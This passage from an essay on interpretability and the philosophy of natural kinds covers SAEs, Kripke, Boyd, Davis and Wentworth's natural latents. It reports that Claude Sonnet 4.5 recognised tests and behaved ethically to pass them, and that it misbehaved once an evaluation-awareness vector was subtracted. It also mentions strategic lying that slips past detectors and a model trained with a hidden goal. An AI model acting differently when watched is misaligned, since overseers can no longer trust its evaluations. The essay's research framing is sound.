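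The comparisons in which SAEs did badly all involved concepts that researchers had named beforehand. One tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Those that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the model's original activations. In another, covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting whether a text contained a concept. For steering, asking the model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening a latent. Peng and colleagues say the SAE did worse at detection because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. They don't think these results show that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they cite newer studies with better results. They also grant that some researchers consider steering and other tasks with known concepts more important. Still, the comparisons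 show that making a feature readable can make it less useful for prediction and steering.

### Judging interpretations by their results

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It announced a change of course in late 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test, such as detecting deception in future systems. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses an example from Anthropic to show that simple methods can beat complex ones.

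When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had become good at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for *evaluation awareness* from its activations. A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. After the subtraction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough.

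Pragmatic interpretability supports the conventionalist in dropping the demand that a feature match a natural unit of the model, but it offers no special support for features that people understand. Nobody had to show that the vector matched such a unit, because the team's standard is success at a task. A vector that nobody understood could also meet that standard. The team warns against relying on readable labels. If a latent affects the output and seems, from the texts that activate it, to represent evaluation awareness, the team considers that weak evidence. It prefers evidence that a vector made from prompts about evaluation changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. The team had also predicted that classifiers built from readable latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but for the most part they did not.

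Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also want researchers to judge interpretability by its uses. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes beyond interpretability itself. They favour this standard partly because they take practical success as evidence that a finding reflects how the model really behaves and is not an artefact of the method. A conventionalist cannot simply adopt this reasoning, because it treats usefulness as evidence of truth, not as a substitute for it.

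### Communication, prediction and truth

The third premise conflates several aims, and a readable feature may be enough for some of them but not others. It may be enough for communication if people can use it to discuss a model, and for prediction and steering if it helps people anticipate or change what the model does. It may also give a true account of the computation, if the model computes with something that has the stated content.

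Readability comes closest to being enough when the purpose is communication. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis. She needs to know whether the system relied on clinically relevant signs, which she cannot learn from a list of pixels. But she also wants the explanation to be true. If it cites the edge of a tumour when the system actually relied on a mark left by the scanner, she will understand the explanation but may trust the diagnosis when she should not.

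Whether understandable features are enough for prediction and steering depends on how far new cases differ from those that researchers have tested. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions of equal length for red, blue, square and circle, and represents a red square by adding the directions for red and square. An SAE trained only on red squares, blue squares and blue circles could learn one latent for each combination. All three latents would have readable labels, and the SAE would reconstruct every familiar example exactly. A defender of SAEs could say that people want to know whether the model represents these colours and shapes, and that they can learn this from the labels.

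Now someone shows the model a red circle. To reconstruct the model's activations exactly, the SAE would have to add *red square* and *blue circle* and subtract *blue square*. But the usual design does not allow negative strengths, so the closest it can get is *red square* and *blue circle*, each at half strength. If a later part of the model responds to red, someone relying on these latents would predict only half the actual response. The readable description worked for the old examples but fails here because it combines colour and shape, which the model treats separately.

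Researchers have found similar problems in real models. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a classifier could accurately read a property from a model's activations, but changing the activations along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They also point out that a method that learns from changes in the data can't separate two properties that always change together, as sentiment and topic might in a set of texts. A latent labelled *sentiment* might then seem to work well until someone tests it on a cheerful text about a gloomy topic. They argue that researchers need to work out when success on a proxy task should carry over to new conditions, though they do not reject pragmatic interpretability.

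A readable feature is not enough for a true account of the computation. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why this can matter even to people who care only about results. When auditors subtracted a vector labelled *evaluation awareness*, the model's rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8%. Perhaps the model misbehaved more because it no longer detected that it was in a test, in which case the auditors uncovered an existing problem. But the vector may also have carried something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused behaviour the model would never otherwise have shown. The label is equally readable under either explanation, and the measured rise is the same. Google DeepMind doubts that the vector created the misbehaviour, but considers the possibility important to check. Anyone who wants to know whether the model is safe to release has to find out which explanation is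 true.

### Why "weed" can be a convention and a label can still be wrong

The first premise may be false, as realists about gold will insist. Even if it is true, it doesn't follow that an interpretation can be correct just because people understand it. For example, gardeners decide which plants count as weeds, but once they have decided, it is a matter of fact whether a weeding robot keeps track of them.

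Freiesleben proposes that part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the model encounters instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. Neither condition requires the concept to be a natural kind. He counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, and *metro* is one of his examples.

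Suppose researchers find a direction in the robot's network that becomes active for every weed in a lawn, and they label it *weed*. All the weeds in this lawn have broad leaves and the grass does not, so *broad-leaved plant* would fit the observations equally well. The researchers then test the robot in a bed of lettuce. If the direction becomes active for the lettuce, and the robot pulls the lettuce up unless they suppress the direction, then the direction was tracking broad leaves. The label *weed* was wrong, even though people invented the category and any gardener could understand it.

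Joshi and colleagues make a related point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, what researchers can learn about a model depends on what they can do to it. They could not have told the two labels apart without the lettuce, but the difference it revealed already existed in the robot.

A conventionalist can reply that tracking comes in degrees. If the direction is active for 95% of weeds and 5% of other plants, someone has to decide whether that is close enough for the label. Freiesleben agrees that models usually represent concepts only approximately. This leaves some room for convention, since people with different purposes may reasonably set different thresholds, though their choice doesn't change how often the direction is active for weeds or for other plants.

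The argument therefore goes wrong because "underlying cluster" is ambiguous. If all concepts are human constructs, a feature's content does not have to match a grouping that exists in the world independently of us, but its label must still match what is going on in the model. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an essay by realists about concepts, describes the central challenge of interpretability as translating a network's internal concepts faithfully into human ones. Conventionalists can accept this comparison too, because a translation from French to English can be wrong even though people invented both languages.

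### Is usefulness the only standard?

The conventionalist's best reply is that nobody can compare a label directly with the model's computation. Researchers can only test the label, either by predicting when a direction will be active or by steering, which means changing the direction and watching the output. On this view, calling an account true just means that it would be useful in a very wide range of tests, and there is no further fact for it to get right. A conventionalist would say the robot's label was wrong because it was not useful in the lettuce bed.

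This is a serious reply, but it gives up much of the original argument. A feature can be easy to understand and useful in every test so far, yet fail the next one. If usefulness means success in every possible test, being understandable is not enough to make a feature useful, and researchers must do the same work that a realist would ask of them. The two sides would still disagree about whether truth explains this kind of usefulness or simply consists in it, but that would make little difference to their experiments.

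It would make a difference if researchers settled for usefulness in the tests they happen to have, a danger Google DeepMind itself warns of. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could do very well on a proxy task but miss a model that lies strategically. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that people who know why a method works are better placed to tell when it will stop working. He compares the alternative to fixing broken software by changing settings until the problem goes away. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of the DeepMind approach, adds that if researchers must compete on practical measures, work that improves scores on those measures will crowd out work that produces understanding.

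Conventionalists can answer that a demanding standard is of little help if nothing meets it. Gao admits that every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. For example, to test whether people's descriptions of features can stand in for the features, researchers replace the model's real activations with those the descriptions predict and see whether the model performs worse. To test a proposed mechanism, they switch off everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind.

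An experiment could test whether it matters that an explanation matches the model, beyond its being useful. Researchers would collect pairs of explanations that people find equally easy to understand and that do equally well on a proxy task, but only one of which passes the stricter tests. They would then try both under conditions chosen in advance, such as unfamiliar kinds of prompts, much longer tasks or a later version of the model. If both kinds of explanation kept working equally often, this would support the conventionalist. If the ones that passed the stricter tests kept working more often, matching the model would matter in a way that the proxy task didn't measure.

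Such an experiment would be easier with models whose inner workings researchers partly know. In one study that Google DeepMind describes, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Because the correct answer was known in advance, a clear and helpful explanation could still be shown to be false. The study was an imperfect test of interpretation because the investigators had access to a set of training documents, some of them obviously suspicious, and could find the goal through clever searches without learning how the model represented it.

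## The case that good categories follow real clusters and causes

Realists grant that people choose their words and decide what to study, but deny that this makes every concept a human construct. They often start from the fact that people can use a category for thousands of years and then discover they were wrong about what belongs in it. This is hard to explain on Locke's theory, because he thought people decide what gold is by listing the qualities they use to recognize it.

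### Could gold turn out to be blue?

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke imagines discovering that the air around gold mines has always caused an optical illusion, and that gold is really blue. He thinks the newspapers would announce that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Conversely, iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold to an untrained eye, but we don't classify this compound of iron and sulphur as gold.

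Kripke argues that people use "gold" as a name for a kind that some of them have come across. Others learn the name from them and use it for the same kind, even if they know little about it. The yellow colour helps people find gold but does not define it. On this view, Locke's children and adults listed different qualities but were talking about the same metal, which some of them knew more about than others.

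Kripke also rejects the looser theory that a thing belongs to a kind if it has most of the properties on some list. The explorers who first described tigers could have been wrong about the stripes, the four legs and everything else, and still have been describing tigers. An animal that matched their description perfectly would not be a tiger if it turned out to be a reptile.

Kripke then separates what we could discover from what could have been the case. Chemists could discover that gold does not have atomic number 79, since atomic theory might be false. But if the theory is true, Kripke argues, nothing with a different atomic number could have been gold. He imagines a history in which pyrites filled all the mountains that actually contain gold. Even if the people there called the pyrites "gold", we should describe this as a world with pyrites in place of gold. If a kind could not have lacked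 a certain property, philosophers call that property part of the kind's essence. Kripke claims that scientists have to discover essences by investigation.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached similar conclusions independently. He argued that if cats turned out to be robots, we would say that cats are not animals, rather than that there are no cats. In his best-known example, the lakes and rivers of a distant planet contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Putnam held that this liquid is not water, although someone who knew no chemistry would think of both liquids in the same way. Scholz and Vosgerau point out an advantage of this view: scientists with conflicting theories of water can still be talking about the same stuff, which they could not do if each theory gave "water" its own meaning.

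A conventionalist can accept all these verdicts but say they are about language. English speakers classify gold by its hidden structure, but jewellers who cared only about appearance could have used one word for gold and pyrites. Realists can reply that people chose to classify by hidden structure but did not choose what structure they would find. Kripke says we only suppose that tigers form a kind. If investigation showed two sorts of tiger with nothing to do with each other, there would be two kinds.

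This reply works against the claim that we make up the kinds, but it leaves another problem, because every sample belongs to many kinds at once. As Scholz and Vosgerau explain, someone who points at an echidna and names it is also pointing at a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so contact with the animal does not settle which kind she has named. Limiting each thing to one natural kind would remove the problem, but it would also rule out most of the kinds that scientists study, and few philosophers accept that. Chemistry has the same problem, as the ten varieties of tin showed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers of chemistry now debate how well chemical kinds support the view that microscopic structure alone determines a kind.

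### Quine on similarity and prediction

Kripke says little about why kinds are useful for prediction. Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* takes up that question, beginning with two puzzles about evidence. One is Goodman's puzzle about grue emeralds, and the other is the philosopher Carl Hempel's puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is a non-black non-raven, so it supports the second statement just as a black raven supports the first. It seems to follow that someone could study the colour of ravens by looking at leaves.

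Quine's answer to both puzzles is that a predicate is projectible only if it picks out a kind. Ravens, emeralds and green things are kinds, but grue things and non-ravens, which include leaves and teapots, are not. We still need to know what makes something a kind. Quine thought that the ideas of kind and similarity were too closely related for either to explain the other, and that logic could not define either.

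Quine argued that some of our sense of similarity must be innate, since nobody could learn from experience if all experiences seemed equally alike. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he credits natural selection with this sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits regularities in nature and leads to successful predictions. He adds that our standards change as we learn, and that scientific theories eventually provide new ones. Colour matters a lot to an animal looking for fruit but much less to a chemist. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, yet zoologists group it with the kangaroo.

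This explains our preference for "green" better than Goodman's history of word use does, because it also covers infants and animals, which have no words. But it does not show that the preference is correct. Natural selection has acted only on past behaviour, and until 2031 an animal that expected emeralds to be grue would behave just like one that expected them to be green, so selection could not have favoured either. Scientists also established the theory of evolution by induction, so using it to explain why induction works is circular. Quine was untroubled by this, but anyone who objects to it will want a difference between green and grue that does not depend on what has succeeded so far.

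### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis held that there is such a difference, and that it lies in the properties themselves. He thought that a few properties are perfectly natural, and the usual candidates are physical properties such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the more complicated their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Goodman had argued that which predicates look simple depends on which ones we start with, and Lewis's theory fixes the starting point. In terms of physical properties, "green" needs a long definition about how surfaces reflect light. "Grue" needs that definition, a similar one for "blue", a date and a condition about when someone examines the object. So green is more natural than grue whichever language people speak.

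Lewis also needed natural properties for his theory of scientific laws, which Scholz and Vosgerau summarise. He thought that the laws of nature are the axioms of the system that describes everything that happens most simply and informatively. But if the system could use any predicate, someone could invent a predicate "F" and define it so that things are F only in a world that matches ours in every detail. "Everything is F" would then be one short law that implied every truth about the world, and it would be useless. Lewis blocked this by requiring the axioms to refer only to perfectly natural properties.

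Some philosophers who otherwise follow Lewis think this requirement is too strict. They would let each science start from its own basic predicates, and some think even a random set would do. People could then choose their vocabulary, but a poor choice would lead to a poor system, so the facts would still limit how good a system anyone could build. This makes the view a useful compromise for realists.

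Lewis's theory explains what is wrong with "grue" without appealing to anyone's habits, which Goodman's could not do. But it does not prove that the emeralds will be green. A world where all emeralds turn out to be grue involves no contradiction, so the theory depends on the assumption that predictions about natural properties are more likely to come true. It is also impossible to tell whether a property is natural just by inspecting it. Physicists think mass and charge are basic because theories that use them have succeeded, and they judged those theories using predicates they already trusted.

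### How a species holds together

Most of the categories that people use to make predictions are more like ducks than like mass or charge. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, looks for the basis of such categories in causes. He begins with a problem for Locke. Suppose every sample of a substance so far has dissolved in acid because of its hidden structure. This gives us reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if it probably has a similar structure. If people drew the boundary of the substance arbitrarily, we have no reason to think it does, and even a guess would be unjustified. Boyd thinks Locke may have noticed the problem, because Locke advised people with experience of natural bodies to define substances by qualities they had observed together. But boundaries drawn this way depend partly on which qualities occur together in nature.

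Boyd proposes that many natural kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. In physiology, homeostasis refers to the processes that keep conditions in the body, such as temperature, steady. Members of a homeostatic kind tend to share a family of properties because certain mechanisms keep those properties together, but no single property is essential. Scientists have to find out which properties and mechanisms matter, and how much.

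Mallards are a good example. Most mallards have webbed feet and a broad bill, feed at the surface of the water and court in the same way, and most adult males have a green head in the breeding season. A mallard that is white or cannot fly is still a mallard. These properties stay together mainly because mallards breed with one another. Each chick gets a mixture of genes from two parents, so over many generations a useful new trait can spread from one family to the whole population, and no family drifts far from the rest for long. Similar habitats also favour similar bodies. Because of these causes, a biologist who has dissected twenty mallards can predict a good deal about the next one.

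Boyd's theory resembles the theory of tigers that Kripke rejected, since both involve a list of properties that members usually have. But Kripke rejected a list in the minds of speakers, while Boyd's list contains the properties the animals actually have, including ones that nobody has noticed, so the explorers could have been wrong about all of them.

Conventionalists often object that species have blurred boundaries. Mallards breed with American black ducks, for example, and their offspring can be fertile. If a natural boundary separated the two species, they argue, there should be a fact about which side each hybrid is on. Boyd answers that we should expect blurred boundaries if species are real, because new species evolve from old ones through intermediate populations. Inventing a sharp boundary would make the classification neater but hide the variation on which evolution depends.

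This reply succeeds. Someone may have to decide what to call a hybrid, but mallards and penguins are different species whatever anyone decides. The objection would work only if every real division had to be sharp, and few kinds are divided as sharply as the elements. However, Boyd's account does not cover every natural kind. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so if a bacterial species is a kind, something other than interbreeding must keep its members alike. Electrons all have the same charge without any mechanism that keeps them alike.

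### Kinds that exist because of what people do

Clusters that exist only because of social practice are a harder case for realists. Boyd accepts that some categories are largely conventional. He contrasts "gene", whose definition should depend almost entirely on what biologists discover, with "fish fork", whose definition can be mostly arbitrary because nobody needs it to explain anything. The legal definition of marriage in New York State is a mixture, since it requires consent, which helps explain how people behave, but also includes rules about which clergy may perform the ceremony. For Boyd, the more people use a category for prediction and explanation, the more closely its definition has to fit the causes of things.

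Hacking thought that looping effects kept social categories from being natural kinds. Boyd replies that realists can accept any amount of causal influence from a classification on the things it classifies. They deny only that adopting a classification can change things without any causes in between. Looping effects work through such causes, which researchers can study. If psychiatrists adopted a new diagnosis in private and nobody behaved differently as a result, the diagnosis would not change the patients.

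Boyd's reply succeeds, but it supports only a weaker realism than the one that fits gold, because these kinds depend on someone having classified people in the past. Classification might also affect people in ways too complicated to predict. If so, the category would be a poor basis for prediction, and by Boyd's own standard it would not be a natural kind.

### Clusters in thingspace

Realism also has a statistical version, which describes clusters without first identifying their causes. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines "thingspace", which is like the space for metal samples but has a dimension for every property a thing can have, down to each part of a robin's DNA. Heavier robins are usually larger, so the points for robins lie roughly along a line in the dimensions of mass and volume.

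If we placed every bird in this space, robins, sparrows and pigeons would form tight clusters near the centre. Eagles and falcons would form another cluster nearby, with penguins and ostriches further out. Yudkowsky holds that these clusters exist first and that people form the concept *bird* by noticing them. People can use a definition such as "feathered flying things" to direct someone to the right cluster, even though penguins do not fly.

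But someone has to say which points count as close. Yudkowsky asks us to arrange the birds by a measure of distance that matches human judgements of similarity as well as possible. A conventionalist will say that the clusters then partly describe human judgement. The choice of units can also change which points are neighbours. If we record mass in grams instead of kilograms, distances along that dimension become a thousand times larger. Yudkowsky's space also has separate dimensions for mass, volume and density, although any two of these determine the third, so mass and volume count extra in the measure of distance.

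### What a redrawn boundary costs

We can avoid the problem of distance by asking how well a label lets us predict a thing's other properties. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, Zack Davis (2019) uses this idea to answer arguments like the one in Alexander's essay about whales. He agrees that ancient sailors had good reason to group dolphins with fish. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly guess that they have fins and a streamlined shape. But it would be wrong to guess that dolphins lay eggs, as about 97% of known fish species do.

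Davis thinks that someone who calls dolphins fish, as Alexander allows, can still predict that they give birth to live young only if she keeps the old category in mind and changes just the word. In his example, things called Foos have three measurements close to 1, 2 and 3, and things called Quuxes have measurements close to 2, 4 and 6. Someone decides to call both groups Foos. She then finds an object whose first measurement is 2 and predicts that the others are 4 and 6. If she were using the enlarged category to make the prediction, and it contained equal numbers of both groups, she would predict the averages, 3 and 4.5. To get the right answer, she must still know that measurements near 2, 4 and 6 occur together.

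A simple calculation shows how much a redrawn boundary can cost. Suppose there are two groups of 50 things. Each thing in one group has a 0.9 chance of having a certain trait, and each thing in the other has a 0.1 chance. We can measure uncertainty about the trait in bits with the formula

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability that a thing has the trait. Without a label, p is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once we know which group the thing belongs to, p is either 0.9 or 0.1, and in both cases the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The label has therefore given us 0.53 bits of information about the trait.

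Suppose we now move ten members of the first group under the second label, choosing them without looking at the trait. Things under the first label still have a 0.9 chance of having the trait. The second label now covers 60 things, and we should expect 9 + 5 = 14 of them to have the trait, so the chance is 0.23 and the uncertainty is 0.78 bits. The average uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.47 + 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.66 bits, so the label now gives us only 0.34 bits. If we assign labels at random, the chance is 0.5 under both and we learn nothing from them.

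| Labels | Chance of the trait under the first label | Chance under the second label | Information about the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
| Ten members moved | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.34 bits |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Moving a fifth of one group thus removes more than a third of the information. The loss is the same for everyone who uses the new labels to predict this trait, whatever their values.

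Davis has a similar example about a social practice. Suppose two thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. An applicant can work out the pay from the title, which gives her 0.92 bits of information about it. If employers then give grand titles to half of the badly paid jobs to please their staff, the title gives her only 0.25 bits. People invented job titles and could change them whenever they liked, but they could not give grand titles to badly paid jobs and keep the titles as informative.

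A conventionalist can accept all this and reply that prediction is only one purpose of categories, and that a kinder or more convenient label may justify losing 0.19 bits. Davis does not deny that people sometimes agree on boundaries that fit the facts less well because they are easier to coordinate on. But he distinguishes between reasons for ignoring a subject and reasons for misdescribing it. A political map can leave out all mountains, but a map of mountains should not leave out Everest because the mapmaker's sister died there. He thinks a category is good "because it helps us think about the things we care about". This is a sound account of what categories are for when people want to know something, but it does not show that a legislature drafting a tax on fish oil must choose its categories for the same purpose.

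### Who chooses the traits?

The calculation also depends on which trait we pick. Suppose the ten things we moved, like dolphins among mammals, resemble the second group in another trait. They have a 0.1 chance of having it, while the other 40 members of their original group have a 0.9 chance. For this trait, the original labels give 0.33 bits and the redrawn ones give 0.51. Grouping dolphins with fish makes us better at predicting fins and worse at predicting how they reproduce. Davis accepts this and says dolphins belong to one cluster when we consider the traits water animals share and to another when we consider the traits mammals share. But then the conventionalist can say that we choose the category by choosing the traits.

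Realists can reply that some labels are informative about many traits, including ones that nobody considered when drawing the boundary. Suppose the two original groups differ in ten traits, each with a chance of 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and that the traits are independent within each group. Someone who cares about only one trait could label things by that trait instead, which would give her a full bit about it. But a thing with that trait has only a 0.82 chance of having any given one of the others, so she would get 0.32 bits about each of those. Adding up the information about each trait gives 3.9 bits for her label and 5.3 bits for the original groups. Her label would have the higher total only if there were three traits or fewer. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in the nineteenth century that white things have little in common except being white, while people who study a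 real kind can expect to keep finding new properties that its members share.

This reply shows that people cannot make a narrow category broadly informative by deciding to care about it. But people still have to choose which traits to count. Someone could fill the list with traits like grue, and the ugly duckling theorem shows that counting every possible trait equally would not help. The statistical version of realism therefore also needs a reason, such as Lewis's natural properties or Boyd's causal mechanisms, to count some traits and ignore others.

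Boyd's mechanisms are the more practical choice because researchers can look for them. Traits such as fins and lungs belong on the list because they have causes and effects that biologists can study, while a trait invented by joining unrelated conditions with "or" usually has no single cause. But more than one mechanism shaped dolphins. They produce milk and breathe air because they inherited these traits from land mammals. They have fins and a streamlined body because natural selection favoured those traits in swimming animals, including fish. Both explanations are true, but the first supports grouping dolphins with mammals and the second supports grouping them with fish.

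## Natural latents and the claim that different minds find the same concepts

The dispute about dolphins turns on which traits to count. A more recent version of realism does not begin with a list of traits. It divides some piece of the world into parts and asks what information the parts share. John Wentworth, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, has developed this idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis. It combines three claims:

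1. The world has compact summaries. For most physical systems, everything that matters for predicting distant things fits into a summary far shorter than a full description of the system.
2. Most human concepts are summaries of this kind.
3. Many different sorts of mind, including artificial ones, would arrive at roughly the same summaries.

A gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs to know only how far the gear has turned. Wentworth thinks such compact summaries must be common, because science could hardly work without them. Billions of things might affect a sled's speed, yet a scientist who controls about a dozen of them will get nearly the same speed every time.

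Any of these claims could be true without the others. The world might have compact summaries that people have mostly missed. People and neural networks might also share concepts because language models learn from text that people wrote. *Natural Abstractions* also separates the hypothesis from the mathematics that Wentworth uses to describe these summaries, since different minds might still converge on the same concepts even if the mathematics is wrong.

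### What makes a latent natural

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give the most developed version of the mathematics in *Natural Latents*. They use "latent" to mean a variable that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. The word has a different meaning when applied to sparse autoencoders.

Take two chunks of gas from different places in a container that has settled down to an even temperature. Let X₁ be the exact state of every molecule in one chunk and X₂ the exact state of every molecule in the other. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

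- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature of the whole gas. Given that temperature, the movements of the molecules in one chunk do not help predict those in the other, because many collisions have wiped out any other connection between them.

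Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A complete description of the first chunk is a mediator, since someone who has it can learn nothing more from the first chunk. A variable that always equals 7 is redundant, since no observation is needed to work it out. A variable that meets both conditions contains what the chunks have in common and nothing else.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin has some fixed chance p of landing heads, and we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. We flip it 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The bias p is an exact mediator between the two batches, because once we know p, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second.

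The bias is also nearly redundant, because we could learn almost the same thing about the coin from either batch. The proportion of heads in a batch of n flips typically differs from p by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For a fair coin and 1,000 flips, this is √(0.25/1,000), or 0.016, so one batch might give 0.512 and the other 0.495. The bias is therefore nearly a natural latent.

With one flip per batch, the bias is not a natural latent. It is still a mediator, but the standard error is now 0.5, so we learn very little about p from one flip. If the first flip lands heads, the second has a two-thirds chance of landing heads too, because both depend on the bias. No other variable would meet both conditions exactly. A redundant variable must have the same value whichever flip we calculate it from. Since all four combinations of heads and tails can occur, only a constant would qualify,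 and a constant would not explain why the flips are related.

Even for the large batches, "nearly" needs qualifying, because the formal conditions measure errors in bits and no number of flips reveals every decimal place of p. We could round p to the nearest tenth, and a single batch would give us the right value about 90% of the time. But rounding would weaken mediation, because a coin whose bias rounds to 0.5 could have a true bias anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. Even if we knew the rounded value, 540 heads in the first batch would lead us to expect more than 500 in the second. So how good a summary the bias is depends partly on how much precision we need.

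Wentworth and Lorell use a cruder fact in their own calculation, namely whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

### Why natural latents translate

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which must be a mediator. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. By the theorem, she has this guarantee, whatever mediator Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

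To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Alice's latent has two values, hot and cold, and either chunk of gas reveals which is correct. Bob describes the gas in terms Alice has never heard of. Suppose that under one of his values, "blick", the gas was equally likely to be hot or cold. Because Bob's latent is a mediator, the two chunks would be independent given "blick", like two coin tosses. Half the time, one chunk would then indicate hot and the other cold. But redundancy means that the chunks always agree, so each of Bob's values must settle whether the gas is hot or cold.

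In the other direction, Bob could use a complete description of either the first chunk or the second as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of his in both cases, she must be able to work it out from either chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, so they contain the same information, though they may encode it differently.

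The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only nearly met. In the coin example, the bias is an exact mediator and the more frequent side is nearly redundant, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side is more frequent. This bound is twice the error in the redundancy condition.

This partly answers a problem Quine made famous, that two theories can make the same predictions but explain them in completely different ways. Alice's and Bob's theories may still differ in many ways, but any natural latent in Alice's can be recovered from Bob's. A conventionalist who thinks concepts could vary without limit among people who predict equally well has to explain why these cases are exceptions.

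However, "a function of" is a weak relation. Bob might list the speed of every molecule in a chunk and never calculate an average. The temperature is a function of his list, but he has no concept of temperature. Similarly, a language model's activations may contain information about refusal that the model does not use. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that real systems will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that can pass on only a little information benefits from keeping it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system that cannot rely on any one observation benefits from tracking it. This makes convergence plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

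The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. Two feathers from one mallard share that bird's entire genome, so a latent that mediates between them has to describe the individual. Two flocks that live far apart share mostly what is typical of mallards, so a latent that mediates between them describes the species. This helps with the puzzle of what someone names when she points at an echidna, because the individual, the species and the mammals can each be what some set of parts has in common. But people still have to choose the parts, and this choice replaces the choice of traits.

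### How researchers measured agreement between networks

Evidence that networks converge is older than the theorem. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar features and connecting circuits form in different networks. They had found detectors for edges and curves in several vision models of different designs, including some trained on photographs of places rather than objects. They compared the question to asking whether all species have the same kinds of cell. If every species had completely different kinds, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general.

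They thought the hypothesis was probably true but needed more work. Edges and curves may be special cases, because detecting them is an efficient way to encode almost any photograph. It doesn't follow that every network will have a similar detector for dogs. Researchers are also more likely to notice and report a curve detector found in two models than a neuron that responds to cats and cars and is found in only one.

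Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made the bolder claim that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Here the shadows are data such as photographs and sentences, and the hypothesis is that networks are recovering the reality that produced them.

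A vision model and a language model have different activation spaces, so researchers cannot compare their directions one by one. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model represents as similar. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others nearest to it in the vision model's activation space. They did the same for its caption in the language model's space, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average count divided by ten. It is 1 if the two lists always contain the same pairs, and about 0.01 if the neighbours are random.

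Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. But the highest score between pictures and captions was only 0.16, meaning the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

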